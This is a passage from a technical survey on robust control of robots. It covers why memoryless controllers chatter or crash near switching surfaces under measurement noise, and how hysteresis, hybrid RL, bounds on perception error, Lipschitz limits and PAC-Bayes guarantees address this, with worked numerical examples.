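- M is the boundary that two of these sets share. Arbitrarily close to each point of M, there are states from which the motion stays in one set for some time, and others from which it stays in the other.

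For any ε > 0 and any region K that lies more than 2ε inside O, every starting state in K within ε of M has an error signal of size at most ε that keeps the state within ε of M while it remains in K. In obstacle problems, K can be the region that the robot must leave to avoid a crash.

While the error e is constant, the measured state z = x + e satisfies dz/dt = f(z), so z follows a noise-free trajectory and the true state x runs parallel to it. When e jumps, z can land on the other side of M, and x turns back. Sanfelice and colleagues note that the result extends to loops where the noise enters only through the controller, provided the dynamics do not vary too abruptly with the state.

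The boundary M between the "left" and "right" sets has to exist for a topological reason. If the controller works from everywhere in the free space, every state there belongs to one set or the other, and neither set is empty. Because the free space is connected, the two sets must share a boundary. Similarly, if a robot arm may deliver an object to either of two places, the states that lead to one place must border those that lead to the other.

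The argument holds only if the robot uses both routes. If the robot always starts far enough away, a designer can avoid choosing between them by making it pass on the left every time. That does not work when the controller must bring the robot to its target from every free position around the obstacle.

Even without noise, a smooth controller cannot reach a stable target from every state in a plane with an obstacle. Murillo-González and Poveda recall in *Data-Assisted Vision-Based Hybrid Control for Robust Stabilization with Obstacle Avoidance* that the set of states from which a smooth feedback reaches a stable target must have the same topology as ordinary Euclidean space, and a plane with an obstacle does not. Designers often accept this failure when the states that never reach the target form a set of zero area, such as a single curve. But according to *Hybrid Set-Seeking Systems* (2025),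 arbitrarily small perturbations can give this set a positive area.

### Crashing and getting stuck

The theorem implies that the robot stays near the boundary, which is dangerous only if following the boundary leads to a collision. In a simulation by Sanfelice and colleagues, a vehicle steers down the slope of a function that is lowest at the target and rises near a small round obstacle. The function has a saddle in front of the obstacle. The vehicle reached the target in two noise-free runs, but in a third run a measurement error drove it to the saddle and held it there without a collision.

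A controller without memory can therefore keep the robot safe despite noise, for example by braking in front of obstacles. The topology rules out the combination of avoiding the obstacle and reaching the target from every starting point. This distinction is of little help for a drone that must keep moving to stay in the air, because it cannot brake to a stop.

One way to overcome the obstruction is to add noise. In *Noise-Induced Navigation in Non-convex Domains and Compact Manifolds*, Elamvazhuthi (2026) adds random motion to a controller that steers straight towards the target. The noise strength is the squared distance to the target, so it is zero at the target. He proves that the state converges to the target with probability 1 from every starting point.

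However, his model reflects the state at the edge of an obstacle, so he assumes avoidance and proves only arrival. The model also leaves out measurement error. If the obstacle is non-convex, the state may take a long time to escape from the wrong place.

### Giving the controller a memory

A more common remedy is hysteresis, which makes the controller's next label depend on its current one. The controller keeps "pass left" until the measured offset falls below −h, and "pass right" until the offset rises above h. A household thermostat does the same when it switches the heater on at 19 degrees and off at 21.

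If h is larger than e, the label can change at most once. It changes from "left" to "right" only if the measured offset is below −h, which means the true offset is below −h + e and therefore negative. The robot then moves further right. The label could change back only if the true offset rose above h − e, which is positive, and the robot is moving away from that region. The same argument holds with left and right exchanged. The error can still determine which side the robot takes if the robot starts near −h or h, but it cannot keep the robot in the middle.

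Even if a gust carries the robot back across the line, its true offset must change by at least 2(h − e) between two label changes. If its sideways speed never exceeds V, the changes are at least 2(h − e)/V apart in time. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) generalises this result by replacing the offset with a smooth function of the state.

The controller needs more room in exchange. A robot labelled "pass left" may start as far right as −(h + e) and still have to reach r on the left, which takes a forward distance of v(r + h + e)/c. For r = 0.3, e = 0.1, h = 0.15 and equal speeds, this is 0.55 instead of 0.3. The robot may also go the longer way round, because it keeps its label even when the other side has become slightly closer.

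A timer can replace the band. If the controller holds each label for longer than 2e/c, the robot's offset in its direction of motion exceeds e by the end of the first holding period, so the error can no longer reverse the sign of the measured offset. But during that period the robot does not react to anything new. de Priester and Sanfelice (2025), in *A Timer-Based Hybrid Supervisor for Robust, Chatter-Free Policy Switching*, use such a timer to choose among several learned policies. They point out that the usual method, which picks the policy with the highest predicted reward, can chatter under small measurement noise.

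### Hysteresis without a single offset

In most tasks, no single number such as y separates the choices, so Sanfelice and colleagues give each label q its own Lyapunov function V_q, which decreases under that label's control law. The controller may keep its label as long as V_q is at most μ times the smallest of these functions. It may change the label once V_q is at least μ − λ times the smallest, with μ − λ above 1 in their examples. Between these two thresholds it may do either. Without this overlap, a small measurement error could leave the controller with no applicable rule.

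In a simple model of the arm with destinations at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), μ = 2 and λ = 0.7, the destinations are estimated to remain stable under measurement errors of up to about 0.12. This is roughly the smallest distance between the two curves where the label may change.

This estimate is for a state right next to one of the curves. If the state is halfway between the curves and the error can take either sign, an error of half the distance between them is enough to reach either one. The argument for the robot therefore gives a tolerance of only about 0.06.

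The approach also extends to many obstacles. The controller in *Obstacle Avoidance via Hybrid Feedback*, by Berkane, Bisoffi and Dimarogonas, switches a moving point between a mode that approaches the target and one that avoids an obstacle. It guarantees that the point reaches the target and avoids any number of ellipsoidal obstacles in any dimension, and its hysteresis regions rule out infinitely many switches in a finite time.

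### Conditions for robustness to small errors

A controller with memory is part of a hybrid system, whose state combines the robot's position with the remembered label. Such a system has a flow set C, where the state moves with a velocity from F, and a jump set D, where it changes instantly to a value from G. For the robot, a jump changes only the label. Memory alone does not ensure robustness, because a badly defined jump set can be just as sensitive to noise as a switching surface. The standard theory requires the following conditions:

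- C and D are closed, so they include their own boundaries.
- F gives a non-empty, convex set of velocities at every state in C, and G gives at least one new state at every state in D.
- F and G are locally bounded and outer semicontinuous. For F, the second property means that if a sequence of states converges to x, and velocities permitted at those states converge to a limit, then F also permits this limit at x.

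Sanfelice, Goebel and Teel, in *A feedback control motivation for generalized solutions to hybrid systems*, give an example of what can go wrong if the sets are not closed. The state circles the origin, and its distance from the origin halves whenever it meets the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 0), excluding the end points. A state that starts inside the unit circle spirals inwards. But the segment has no width, so an arbitrarily small error can make the controller miss it every time, and the state then circles forever. An equally small error can also trigger many jumps in a very short time.

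Closing the sets makes C the whole plane, so the model also permits motion that crosses the segment without a jump. The solutions of such a closed and suitably averaged model have been proved to be exactly the limits of solutions of the original system under vanishing measurement noise. If a system already satisfies the conditions, vanishing noise therefore adds no new behaviour.

The robot without memory violates these conditions. On the line y = 0, the sideways velocities c and −c are both limits of nearby velocities, so outer semicontinuity requires F to contain both. Convexity then adds every value in between, including zero, so driving straight into the obstacle becomes a solution. The widened switching surfaces of the previous section permit the same average, so that method could not prove this robot safe either. With memory, the velocity under each label is constant, so no averaging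 occurs.

For controllers built from functions V_q as above, Sanfelice and colleagues prove that for every bounded set of starting states and every tolerance, there is a δ* > 0 such that errors below δ* disturb the convergence by no more than that tolerance. As with structural stability, the theorem does not specify how large δ* is, so designers have to work it out from the geometry, as with the condition h > e.

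### Critical points in trained policies

Reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error to maximise a reward, can produce the same fatal surface without anyone designing it. In *Hysteresis-Based RL*, de Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw (2022) use the term "critical point" for a state where a tiny change can send the motion in the opposite direction. They found such points in policies trained with two standard algorithms, PPO and DQN.

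The DQN task is much like the robot example. A simulated vehicle moved forward at speed 1 and chose a sideways speed of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. The reward was symmetric, and the trained policy passed the obstacle on the left when y was positive and on the right when it was negative. With measurement noise of magnitude 0.1, vehicles that started at y = 0.15 and y = −0.15 reached the target, but one that started at y = 0 crashed. In the PPO task, a point on a circle had to reach a target, and with the same amount of noise it got stuck when it started opposite the target.

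HyRL locates the critical points of the trained policy and divides the states into two sets there. It then simulates the motion backwards in time from the critical points to extend each set across the boundary, so that the sets overlap. The algorithm that trained the original policy then trains a new one on each extended set, starting from the original. The controller stores which policy is active and switches only when the measured state leaves that policy's set. HyRL's developers expect the second round of training to be no more demanding than the first, because neither new policy has to learn an abrupt change of direction.

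The tests used five starting states in each task, with either policy active at first and the same noise for the original policies and HyRL. The original policies again got stuck or crashed near the critical points, while HyRL reached the target in all runs. These results show that the mechanism works, but there were too few simulated runs to estimate failure rates well.

The paper also states that the overlap only has to be wider than the magnitude of the noise. If errors can have either sign, the argument for the robot requires twice that width. On the circle, the overlap was about 0.82 radians, which is ample for noise of 0.1. In the obstacle task, the paper infers from the runs only that the overlap is at least 0.11 wide, but the worst case requires more than 0.2.

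### New arrangements of obstacles

In *MultiHyRL*, de Priester, Bell and colleagues (2024) tested a later version of the method in environments that the policy had not encountered in training. They gave a simulated vehicle a small overhead image of its surroundings, along with its distance and direction to the target. They trained it with one obstacle, then deployed it among eight and ten. The controller remembers which obstacle it is avoiding and which side to pass it on.

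The experiment compared MultiHyRL with an ordinary PPO policy from many starting positions under four conditions: no noise, a position error of 0.2 in each coordinate, a heading error of 0.3 radians, and a combination of smaller errors (0.05 and 0.1). The error changed sign at every sampling interval. The PPO policy got stuck from a few starts even without noise, because its network is continuous and so cannot jump from "left" to "right". It got stuck from many more with noise. MultiHyRL reached the target from every start under all four conditions, although its paths without noise were typically slightly longer than the PPO policy's.

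The new environments contained only obstacles of the same radius as in training, spaced so far apart that two were never in view at once. A position error shifted the whole overhead image, but the group did not test blurred or otherwise distorted images. The group also notes that the vehicle's heading creates a second topological obstruction, which the method as tested does not remove.

### Policies that choose their actions at random

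Many recent robot policies sample actions from a learned probability distribution, so they can switch between two options even without measurement error. *WarmPrior* (2026) illustrates this with an obstacle that a robot can pass by two routes. A policy trained to predict the average action steers the robot into the obstacle. A generative policy represents both routes but may choose a different one each time it samples an action, which makes the robot oscillate between them.

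A common countermeasure is to generate a chunk of several future actions and execute them before deciding again. This works like the timer and has the same drawback. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) explains that long chunks make the robot slow to react, while short ones make it more likely to jump between plans. For example, one chunk may lead above an obstacle and the next below it.

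Other designs use memory more directly. *IntentVLA* (2026) gives the policy recent images, which makes consecutive chunks less likely to follow different plans. *IMLE Policy* (2025) generates several candidate plans and chooses the one closest to the previous plan. It periodically drops this requirement because the robot could otherwise keep following a poor route. Both methods make a change of route less likely, which is a weaker result than that of the hysteresis band, which rules out repeated changes for every error below h.

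### Errors of a learned camera map

A designer has to know e to use the band. When the measurement comes from a camera, e includes the error of the network that interprets the image. Murillo-González and Poveda, whose network estimates a vehicle's position from an image, treat this error as bounded noise. A limit on how fast the error changes extends a bound from the training positions to nearby positions, as with the barrier functions learned from demonstrations. Sufficiently dense data therefore keep the error below a chosen ε throughout a bounded region.

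A hybrid controller with two overlapping regions provably avoids the obstacle and brings the vehicle close to its target if the network is good enough. In simulations with a leader and a follower, the follower used camera images to estimate the leader's position. The controller succeeded from two different starts with noisy positions and half of the images missing. It also succeeded when clouds covered part of the image, even with a network trained only on clear images. The error bound does not guarantee success with clouds, because it assumes that each position produces the same image as in training.

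## When the new environment changes what the sensor reports

Rain, glare or a new camera mounting can move a classifier's switching surfaces even if the classifier is unchanged. To check whether the surfaces stay inside the strips a certificate allows, a designer has to convert the change in measurements into a distance between states.

### How far the switching surface moves

Most classifiers compute a numerical score and choose the label from it. Suppose that the state x is a single number, and that the label is "right" when the score φ(y) is positive and "left" otherwise. In training, y = H(x) and the score is zero at the switching point s. The conversion needs two numbers:

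- L is the Lipschitz constant of φ, which means that changing the measurement by some amount changes the score by at most L times that amount.
- c is the lowest rate at which the score φ(H(x)) increases with x. At a distance a from s, the size of the score is therefore at least ca.

Suppose the measurements in a new environment differ from H(x) by at most n at every state, where the difference may vary with state and time. Each score changes by at most Ln. At any state further than Ln/c from s, the original score was larger than Ln in magnitude, so its sign and the label stay the same. Every switching point in the new environment therefore lies within Ln/c of the old one.

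Suppose the sensor of the vehicle on the line reports y = 2x and the score is y itself, so L = 1, c = 2 and s = 0. A bias of 0.5 changes the reading to 2x + 0.5, which is zero at x = −0.25. The vehicle settles there, well inside the safe set, and the shift equals the maximum that the bound allows, 0.5/2. A bias of 2.5 moves the switching point to −1.25. The score is then positive everywhere in the safe set, so the vehicle drives left from any point in the set and passes −1. In still air, the vehicle tolerates any bias smaller than 2.

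A low L alone does not make a classifier robust. Dividing every score by ten divides both L and c by ten, so the switching point moves as far as before.

With images, the bound can be very loose because L reflects the most damaging way to alter the pixels, while c reflects only how the image changes as the vehicle moves. Suppose the score is the sum of 1,000 pixel values plus a constant, and it increases by 2 when the vehicle moves one unit to the right. If every pixel may change by 0.01, the score may change by 10, so the bound allows the switching point to move by 5. But glare that brightens some pixels and darkens others may hardly affect the sum. A designer who has images of the same states in both environments can measure the change in the score directly and divide it by c.

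The vehicle's safety depends only on the labels near the ends, so c isn't strictly necessary. The safe set stays invariant if the training score is above Ln at x = 1 and below −Ln at x = −1. A score of 0.01 at x = 1 keeps the vehicle safe in training, but a change of 0.02 can reverse the label there, even if the scores everywhere else are large.

### Learned perception as a noisy sensor

The bound takes n as given, but nobody has a formula for how a camera image depends on the state. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (Dean, Matni and colleagues, 2019) therefore measures the errors of a learned perception map and treats the map as a noisy sensor. The controller is a linear function of the estimates received so far, so it has no labels or switching surfaces. The dynamics are also linear and known to the designer.

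The perception map p turns an image into an estimate of some of the state variables, such as the vehicle's position. If Px denotes the true values of these variables, the perception error is e(x) = p(H(x)) − Px. Suppose that the error is at most R₀ at the training states, and that within a radius r of each training state x_d it differs from the error at x_d by at most S times the distance. Then

|e(x)| ≤ R₀ + S |x − x_d|

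for every state x within r of x_d.

S depends on the unknown sensor map, so Dean and colleagues estimate it. They collect more images at closely spaced states around each training state and record the steepest slope they observe, Ŝ. The true slope may be steeper between the samples, but they prove that

S ≤ Ŝ (1 + ε/τ) + Lε/τ.

Here every state in the neighbourhood lies within ε of a sample, L is the Lipschitz constant of the error e, and the steepest slope occurs at least τ from x_d. For example, if Ŝ = 0.2, ε = 0.01, τ = 0.1 and L = 1, then S is at most 0.32. However, L and τ describe the same unknown function, so the designer cannot certify S from the samples alone and has to assume values for L and τ.

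The number of samples grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as it does for the barrier functions learned from demonstrations, but does not depend on the number of pixels.

### Keeping the state near the training data

This error bound holds only near the training data, so Dean and colleagues also have to keep the state there. They first bound the distance from a target trajectory that consists of training states. Let D be the largest distance between the actual trajectory and the target, D₀ the largest distance that would occur with perfect perception, and E the largest perception error. Let G be the largest deviation that errors of size 1 or less can cause. Because the loop is linear, the effects add up:

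D ≤ D₀ + GE.

The error bound gives E ≤ R₀ + SD. Substituting this yields the main theorem,

D ≤ (D₀ + GR₀) / (1 − GS),

provided that GS is less than 1 and the right-hand side is at most r. The proof avoids circular reasoning by going forward in time, since the state at each step depends only on errors from earlier steps.

The perception error never exceeds (SD₀ + R₀)/(1 − GS). The 2019 paper omits the factor S from this formula, which makes the bound too low when S is greater than 1.

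For example, let S = 0.2, R₀ = 0.05 and D₀ = 0.1. If G = 2, the state stays within 0.33 of the target. If G = 4, the bound rises to 1.5, and if G is 5 or more, there is no bound. The designer can lower G by making the controller react less to its measurements, but the controller then follows the target less closely, which raises D₀. Dean and colleagues therefore include the condition as a constraint when they compute the controller.

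Conditions like GS < 1 often rule out systems that would work, but Dean and colleagues show that this one cannot be relaxed for some systems. If GS reaches 1 in these systems, some error function with slope S prevents the state from settling at its target. A designer who knows nothing about the error except S has to allow for that function.

### The driving experiment

Dean and colleagues tested the method in the driving simulator CARLA, using 800 × 600 pixel dashboard images. The vehicle, modelled simply as a position and a velocity along each of two axes, had to follow a repeating course. For perception, they tried both a convolutional network trained on about 30,000 images and visual odometry, which estimates the position by matching features in the current image with those in about 200 stored images from known positions.

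Both had errors that satisfied the assumed slope bound around the training states. Over 200 runs, controllers designed with the condition on G kept the vehicle close to the training data, while those designed without it drove the vehicle away from the data until perception failed. Visual odometry also worked, but the theorem does not fully explain that result because visual odometry may violate the smoothness assumption when feature matching fails.

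### New weather needs a new error bound

The theorem assumes that the images during operation come from the same process as the training images. The measured values of R₀ and S describe one sensor map, and new weather or scenery changes that map. Dean and colleagues note that many of their results extend to disturbances that have a bounded effect on the perception map, such as random pixel noise or small obstructions, but someone still has to find the bound for each disturbance.

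If rain changes the estimate by at most ν at each state, the theorem still holds with ν added to R₀. In the example with G = 2, a ν of 0.1 doubles the guaranteed distance from 0.33 to 0.67, and the slope bound must also hold out to that radius. Measuring ν requires images taken in the rain at known positions.

Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019), in *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control*, compared perception errors in clear and rainy weather in CARLA and found that their distributions differed. They also proved that tuning an estimator for the training weather makes it more sensitive to such differences. Their theorem covers linear filters with a fixed gain, which combine a prediction of the state with a noisy measurement. The more mean squared error such a filter is allowed in training, the less sensitive it can be to a change in the noise variance. This holds from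 the error of the Kalman filter, the most accurate filter in training, up to the error of a filter that ignores its measurements.

The effect appears even with a single measurement. Suppose a position has mean 0 and variance 1, and the camera's error has variance 0.1 in clear weather and 1 in rain. The position estimate is K times the camera's reading.

| Gain K | Mean squared error, clear | Mean squared error, rain |
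|---|---|---|
| 0.91 (best in clear weather) | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.52 |

The lower gain relies less on the camera, so it is less accurate in clear weather but degrades less in the rain. This result covers average errors under a change of variance, not a constant bias like the 2.5 that made the vehicle on the line unsafe.

### Estimates that keep the vehicle safe

A real network may not be smooth. *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception* (2022) treats the whole chain from state to estimate as a black box, and assumes neither that it is smooth nor that different states produce different estimates. Without some such assumption, a finite number of samples cannot bound the errors at the states between the sampled ones.

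Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, use the safety requirement to work out which estimates would be safe at each state, then count how often the network's estimates are among them. Their sensor map depends on the state and on environmental parameters, such as lighting and road type, that stay constant during a run.

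They replace perception with an abstraction, which gives a set of possible estimates at each state instead of one. To construct it, they divide the states into rectangular cells and do the following in each cell:

1. They fit a linear function to the network's outputs, which predicts the typical estimate from the true value. This captures systematic bias, such as a tendency to underestimate the offset.
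2. They compute the distance from this typical estimate to the nearest estimate that would make the controller violate the safety requirement in the next step, using the worst state in the cell.
3. They allow every estimate within a radius just below that distance.

The radius therefore comes from the controller and the dynamics, not from the spread of the data. Hsieh and colleagues prove that the loop satisfies the requirement whenever perception returns an estimate from these sets. They also check this on the controller's C code with CBMC, which searches for violations automatically.

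For the vehicle on the line, suppose the label can change every 0.01 units of time. Up to x = 0.99, every reading is safe because the vehicle cannot pass 1 before the next reading. Beyond 0.99, the reading has to be positive. The correct reading there is at least 1.98, so the radius can be anything below 1.98. It can therefore cover a bias of 0.5 but not one of 2.5.

To check whether the real network stays inside the sets, Hsieh and colleagues measure the share of its outputs that do in each cell, using images spread evenly over the cell and the chosen environments. They warn against reading this share as a probability of safety, because nobody knows how often the vehicle will meet each state and environment. An estimate outside the set may also be safe, since the radius allows for the worst state in the cell. But even if 99% of the estimates were inside, a drive with 1,000 images would typically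 include about ten estimates that the proof does not cover.

### Results for roads and crop rows

The first test used a simulated electric car that had to stay in its lane. The images covered roads with two, four and six lanes, by day and at dawn, with offsets of up to 1.2 m and headings of up to 15 degrees either way. Hsieh and colleagues tried 40, 80 and 160 cells. With 160, several cells had more than 90% of the network's outputs inside the safe sets. Smaller cells helped because the linear fit was better and one bad state affected fewer others. The share of outputs inside the safe sets also rose when they tested only on two-lane roads, which suggests the variety of environments accounts for part of the mismatch.

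The share was very low in a band of cells across the middle of the state space. The requirement was that a combined error of offset and heading must never increase. In this band the error is already close to zero, so almost any mistake in perception increases it, and the permitted radius shrinks to zero. Hsieh and colleagues regard the failure at the centre as unimportant, because the car is in the middle of its lane and pointing straight ahead. For the rest of the band, where the car is off-centre but heading back, they suggest looking for a different invariant. The conditions of Poonawala and colleagues apply only at the boundary of the safe set, so they do not require perfect perception in the middle.

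They found nearly the same pattern when they repeated the analysis for a farm robot that drives between rows of plants, using images of corn at three growth stages and tobacco at two.

If the controller and the dynamics have not changed, the safe sets and the proof remain valid in a new environment, and the designer only has to collect new images and count again. Dean and colleagues' guarantee would need new values of R₀ and S, but it bounds the error at states between the samples.

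### Images from a generative network

In *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025) train a generative network g(x, z) to produce an image from the state x and a short list of numbers z, which represents everything else that affects the image, such as light and road texture. Their key assumption is that for every state and every real visual environment, some z produces an image within a fixed tolerance of the real one.

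The verification starts from one initial state. An algorithm bounds the controller's outputs over all images within the tolerance of any generated image, and the known dynamics turn these outputs into a set of possible next states. Repeating this K times gives a set that contains every state the system could reach. If the set contains no unsafe state, the system is safe for K steps from that initial state. Because z may differ between steps, the proof also covers changing light.

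Checking every starting state this way would take too long, so Ma and colleagues draw N of them at random from the distribution of starting states. If v of them pass, then with confidence 1 − δ the probability that a new starting state is safe for K steps is at least

v/N − √(ln(2/δ) / (2N)).

The guarantee is called semi-probabilistic because it is a probability over starting states but a worst case over visual environments. The paper uses N = 2,000 sampled states and δ = 0.05, which makes the square-root term in the bound about 0.03, so the guaranteed probability is only 97% even if every sampled state passes. Reaching 99% would take about 18,400 samples, all of which would have to pass.

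The proofs of the formula and the reachability argument rely on the assumption about the generator. In the later version of the work, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption by searching for the z that best reproduces each held-out image. The average squared error fell quickly as they made z longer. The search may miss the best z, so the true fit could be better than measured.

However, the theorem requires a limit on the error in the worst image, and an average does not provide one. In an image of 64 × 64 pixels with values from 0 to 1, a mean squared error of 0.01 could mean that every pixel is off by 0.1, or that 41 of the 4,096 pixels are black instead of white. Those 41 pixels may be all that is visible of a branch. The held-out images also can't represent conditions that nobody photographed. If the generator has never been trained on snow, there may be no z that produces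 it, in which case the guarantee does not apply.

Ma and colleagues also train the controller so that verification succeeds more often. They start from a controller that already performs well and penalise wide bounds on its reachable states. During training, they gradually increase K and concentrate on starting states that are hard to verify.

They tested the method on a taxiing aircraft and a lane-following car in simulation, and on a real one-tenth-scale car in a miniature city. The 2026 version adds a simulated drone. For each simulated system, they trained the generator on 20,000 images, and for the small car they adapted the CARLA generator with 400 hand-labelled images. In every setting, their controllers had higher guaranteed probabilities of safety than those from three earlier methods. One of these methods could not be used for the drone because it has to verify the controller for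 every possible input image.

These results are for small greyscale images, 8 × 16 pixels for the ground vehicles and 64 × 64 for the drone. The drone's task was to avoid an obstacle, but the safety limits listed for it concern its altitude and tilt. The guarantee ends after K steps, whereas invariance has no time limit.

The percentages from the two methods measure different things. Hsieh and colleagues count single images and make no claim about a whole drive. Ma and colleagues bound the probability that a whole run of K steps is safe, but the bound depends on a property of the generator that they can only partly check.

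### Limiting how strongly the controller reacts

Another approach is to train the controller so that a change in its measurements has little effect on its output. Al Makdah, Krishnan and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Learning Lipschitz Feedback Policies from Expert Demonstrations*, train a continuous controller to imitate an expert while keeping its Lipschitz constant below a limit ℓ. The control selected by a classifier jumps at a switching surface, so no such limit can apply to a classifier directly.

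Suppose that the measurement is off by at most n and that the learned controller differs from the expert by at most η at any state. The control then differs from what the expert would have done with a perfect measurement by at most ℓn + η. Suppose also that under the expert the distance to the target shrinks by a factor ρ < 1 in each step, and that a unit change in the control moves the next state by at most b. Then

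|x_{k+1}| ≤ ρ |x_k| + b(ℓn + η).

If b(ℓn + η) is at most (1 − ρ)r, a state that starts within r of the target stays within r and ends up within about b(ℓn + η)/(1 − ρ) of the target. Their theorem has this form, with ρ calculated from the expert's cost function.

Lowering the limit ℓ reduces the effect of measurement errors, but if ℓ is below the expert's Lipschitz constant, the controller can no longer copy the expert exactly and η increases. In one experiment, Al Makdah and colleagues trained controllers to steer a simulated vehicle along a path, using an expert whose constant was 0.51. With a limit of 1, training reproduced the expert. With a limit of 0.1, the vehicle followed the path poorly even with perfect measurements. When they added measurement errors of up to 0.5, the controller with the limit of 1 got worse, while the one with the limit of 0.1 performed almost as before. A simulated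 wheeled robot showed the same pattern with limits of 50 and 0.5.

They conclude that performance in familiar conditions may trade off against robustness. But they measure robustness by how much a controller's performance drops relative to its own undisturbed performance, so a controller that always outputs zero counts as perfectly robust.

In the path-following experiment, their stability bound favours the copy of the expert over the restricted controller. For the copy, η is 0 and ℓn is 0.51 × 0.5, so ℓn + η is about 0.26. The restricted controller must differ from the expert by at least (0.51 − 0.1) × 2 = 0.82 somewhere in the training region, which has a radius of 2, so its ℓn + η is at least 0.87.

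Reacting weakly to the sensor can even make a system less safe. Suppose the vehicle on the line uses the continuous control u = −ℓ(x + β), where β is a bias in the measured position, and the wind pushes it with w = 0.3. At the ends of the safe set, the vehicle moves inwards for either sign of the bias if ℓ(1 − |β|) > 0.3. With ℓ = 2, this holds for |β| < 0.85. With the more cautious ℓ = 0.5, it holds only for |β| < 0.4, because the controller pushes back less strongly against the wind.

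A limit on ℓ is easier to justify when training data are sparse. If the nearest training state is a distance a away, the learned control differs from the expert's by at most the largest training error plus (ℓ + ℓ*)a, where ℓ* is the expert's Lipschitz constant. Without a limit on ℓ, the learned control could take any value between the samples. *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (Alsmeier, Theiner and colleagues, 2025) uses a bound based on Lipschitz properties to decide how densely to sample an expert that plans its actions by repeated optimisation. The paper also adjusts the training to lower the network's Lipschitz constant, which brought the closed loop closer to the expert's on a simulated pendulum.

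Robustness can also be part of the training objective. The method in *Imitation Learning with Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2020) balances imitation accuracy against the size of the stability margin. When the expert is not optimal, the learned controller may have better local stability than the expert.

*Neural-ESO* (2026) measures tracking error directly, so its results do not depend on how each controller performed before the change. Its controller combines a learned network with an observer that compensates for the network's errors. The table gives the mean error and standard deviation in centimetres for four limits on the network's Lipschitz constant.

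| Limit | Familiar conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.73 ± 2.42 | 1.69 ± 2.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 ± 0.11 | 0.63 ± 0.12 |
| 1.0 | 0.37 ± 0.12 | 1.53 ± 2.07 |
| 2.0 | 1.43 ± 2.11 | 2.59 ± 2.49 |

A limit of 1.0 was better than 0.5 in familiar conditions but worse in changed ones. A limit of 0.2 was worse than 0.5 in both conditions because the network could not fit the data, and 2.0 was worse than 1.0 in both because the network overreacted to noise. The developers chose 1.0, which gives priority to precision in familiar conditions.

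## Guarantees over a distribution of environments

A limit on perception errors or a margin for wind helps only if the designer can bound how much the new environment differs from the old one. For a distributional guarantee, the designer instead infers the controller's failure rate over a distribution D of environments from a sample drawn from D.

### One environment as one data point

Statistical theory offers such inferences for classifiers, but they need independent examples, and successive measurements in a closed loop depend on each other. Majumdar and colleagues avoid this problem by treating a whole run as one example. Their reduction translates each part of a classification problem into a part of a control problem:

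| Learning a classifier | Learning a controller |
|---|---|
| An input, such as an image | An environment E |
| The classifier, which maps the input to a label | The closed loop, which maps E to a whole trajectory |
| The loss on that input | The cost C(E) of that trajectory |

Dependence within a run no longer matters, because each run contributes a single number. The function that maps E to C(E) includes the effects of the switching surfaces, the dynamics and the sensor map. It can be discontinuous, and no explicit formula for it is needed.

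For a guarantee over a distribution of environments, the sample size is the number of environments, not the number of measurements. A thousand flights along the same trail may produce a million images, but they provide little evidence of how a drone will perform on other trails.

### A controller that never failed in testing

The simplest case is a controller that the designer fixes in advance and then tests in N environments from D. With a cost of 0 or 1, the average cost over D is the failure rate p. Hoeffding's inequality states that, with probability at least 1 − α,

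p ≤ (observed failure rate) + √(ln(1/α) / (2N)).

Suppose the controller succeeded in all of 1,000 environments. At 99% confidence (α = 0.01), the inequality bounds its failure rate by 4.8%.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any cost between 0 and 1, but it is loose when failures are rare. If the cost is always 0 or 1, the bound can be calculated exactly. A controller with failure rate p passes all 1,000 independent tests with probability (1 − p)^1000, which drops below 1% once p exceeds 0.46%. Passing all 1,000 tests therefore gives a bound about ten times lower than Hoeffding's.

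Even a 0.46% failure probability allows for a kind of environment in which the controller always fails. Suppose that one in 1,000 copies of the vehicle on the line has its position sensor mounted backwards. The sensor's readings then have the wrong sign, so the vehicle always drives away from the middle and leaves the safe set. The probability that a sample of 1,000 vehicles includes no faulty copy is 0.999^1000, or 37%. The designer would have to test about 4,600 vehicles to have a 99% chance of finding at least one, or about 4.6 million if one in a million had the fault.

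### When training uses the same environments

These calculations no longer hold if the designer used the 1,000 environments to choose the controller, because a flexible controller can fit the peculiarities of those environments. If the designer chose from only 50 candidates, listed in advance, replacing α by α/50 corrects for this and raises the exact bound from 0.46% to 0.85%. But a neural network has infinitely many possible settings of its weights, so α cannot be divided by the number of candidates.

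PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") instead measures how far training moves away from a starting point. Before seeing any training environment, the designer chooses a probability distribution P₀ over controllers, called the prior. Training replaces it with another distribution P, the posterior, and the robot uses a controller drawn at random from P. Majumdar and colleagues carry the standard theorem over to control. With probability at least 1 − α over the draw of the training environments,

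C_D(P) ≤ C_S(P) + √( [KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/α)] / (2N) ).

The terms are:

- C_D(P) is the average cost over all environments in D and all controllers drawn from P. This is the number the designer wants to know.
- C_S(P) is the average cost over the N training environments, again for controllers drawn from P.
- KL(P‖P₀) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. For a finite list of controllers, it is the sum of P(i) ln(P(i)/P₀(i)). It is zero if training changes nothing, and it grows as P concentrates on controllers to which P₀ gave little probability.
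- α is, as before, the accepted probability that the bound is false.

With N = 1,000 and α = 0.01, the square root is 0.066 if P equals P₀. If P₀ spreads its probability evenly over 50 controllers and P puts all of it on one of them, the divergence is ln 50, or 3.9, and the square root rises to 0.080.

The bound can be much looser for neural networks. Suppose P and P₀ are normal distributions with the same variances. Shifting the mean of one weight by one standard deviation adds 0.5 to the divergence. Shifting the means of 1,000 weights this far adds 500 and raises the square-root term to 0.50, which makes the bound nearly useless.

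The inequality holds for any prior P₀, even an inaccurate one. A poor choice only weakens the bound, because training then has to move further from P₀ to find good controllers.

For the final certificate, Majumdar and colleagues use a tighter form of the theorem. Writing c for C_S(P), they compute the largest q between 0 and 1 that satisfies

c ln(c/q) + (1 − c) ln((1 − c)/(1 − q)) ≤ [KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/α)] / N.

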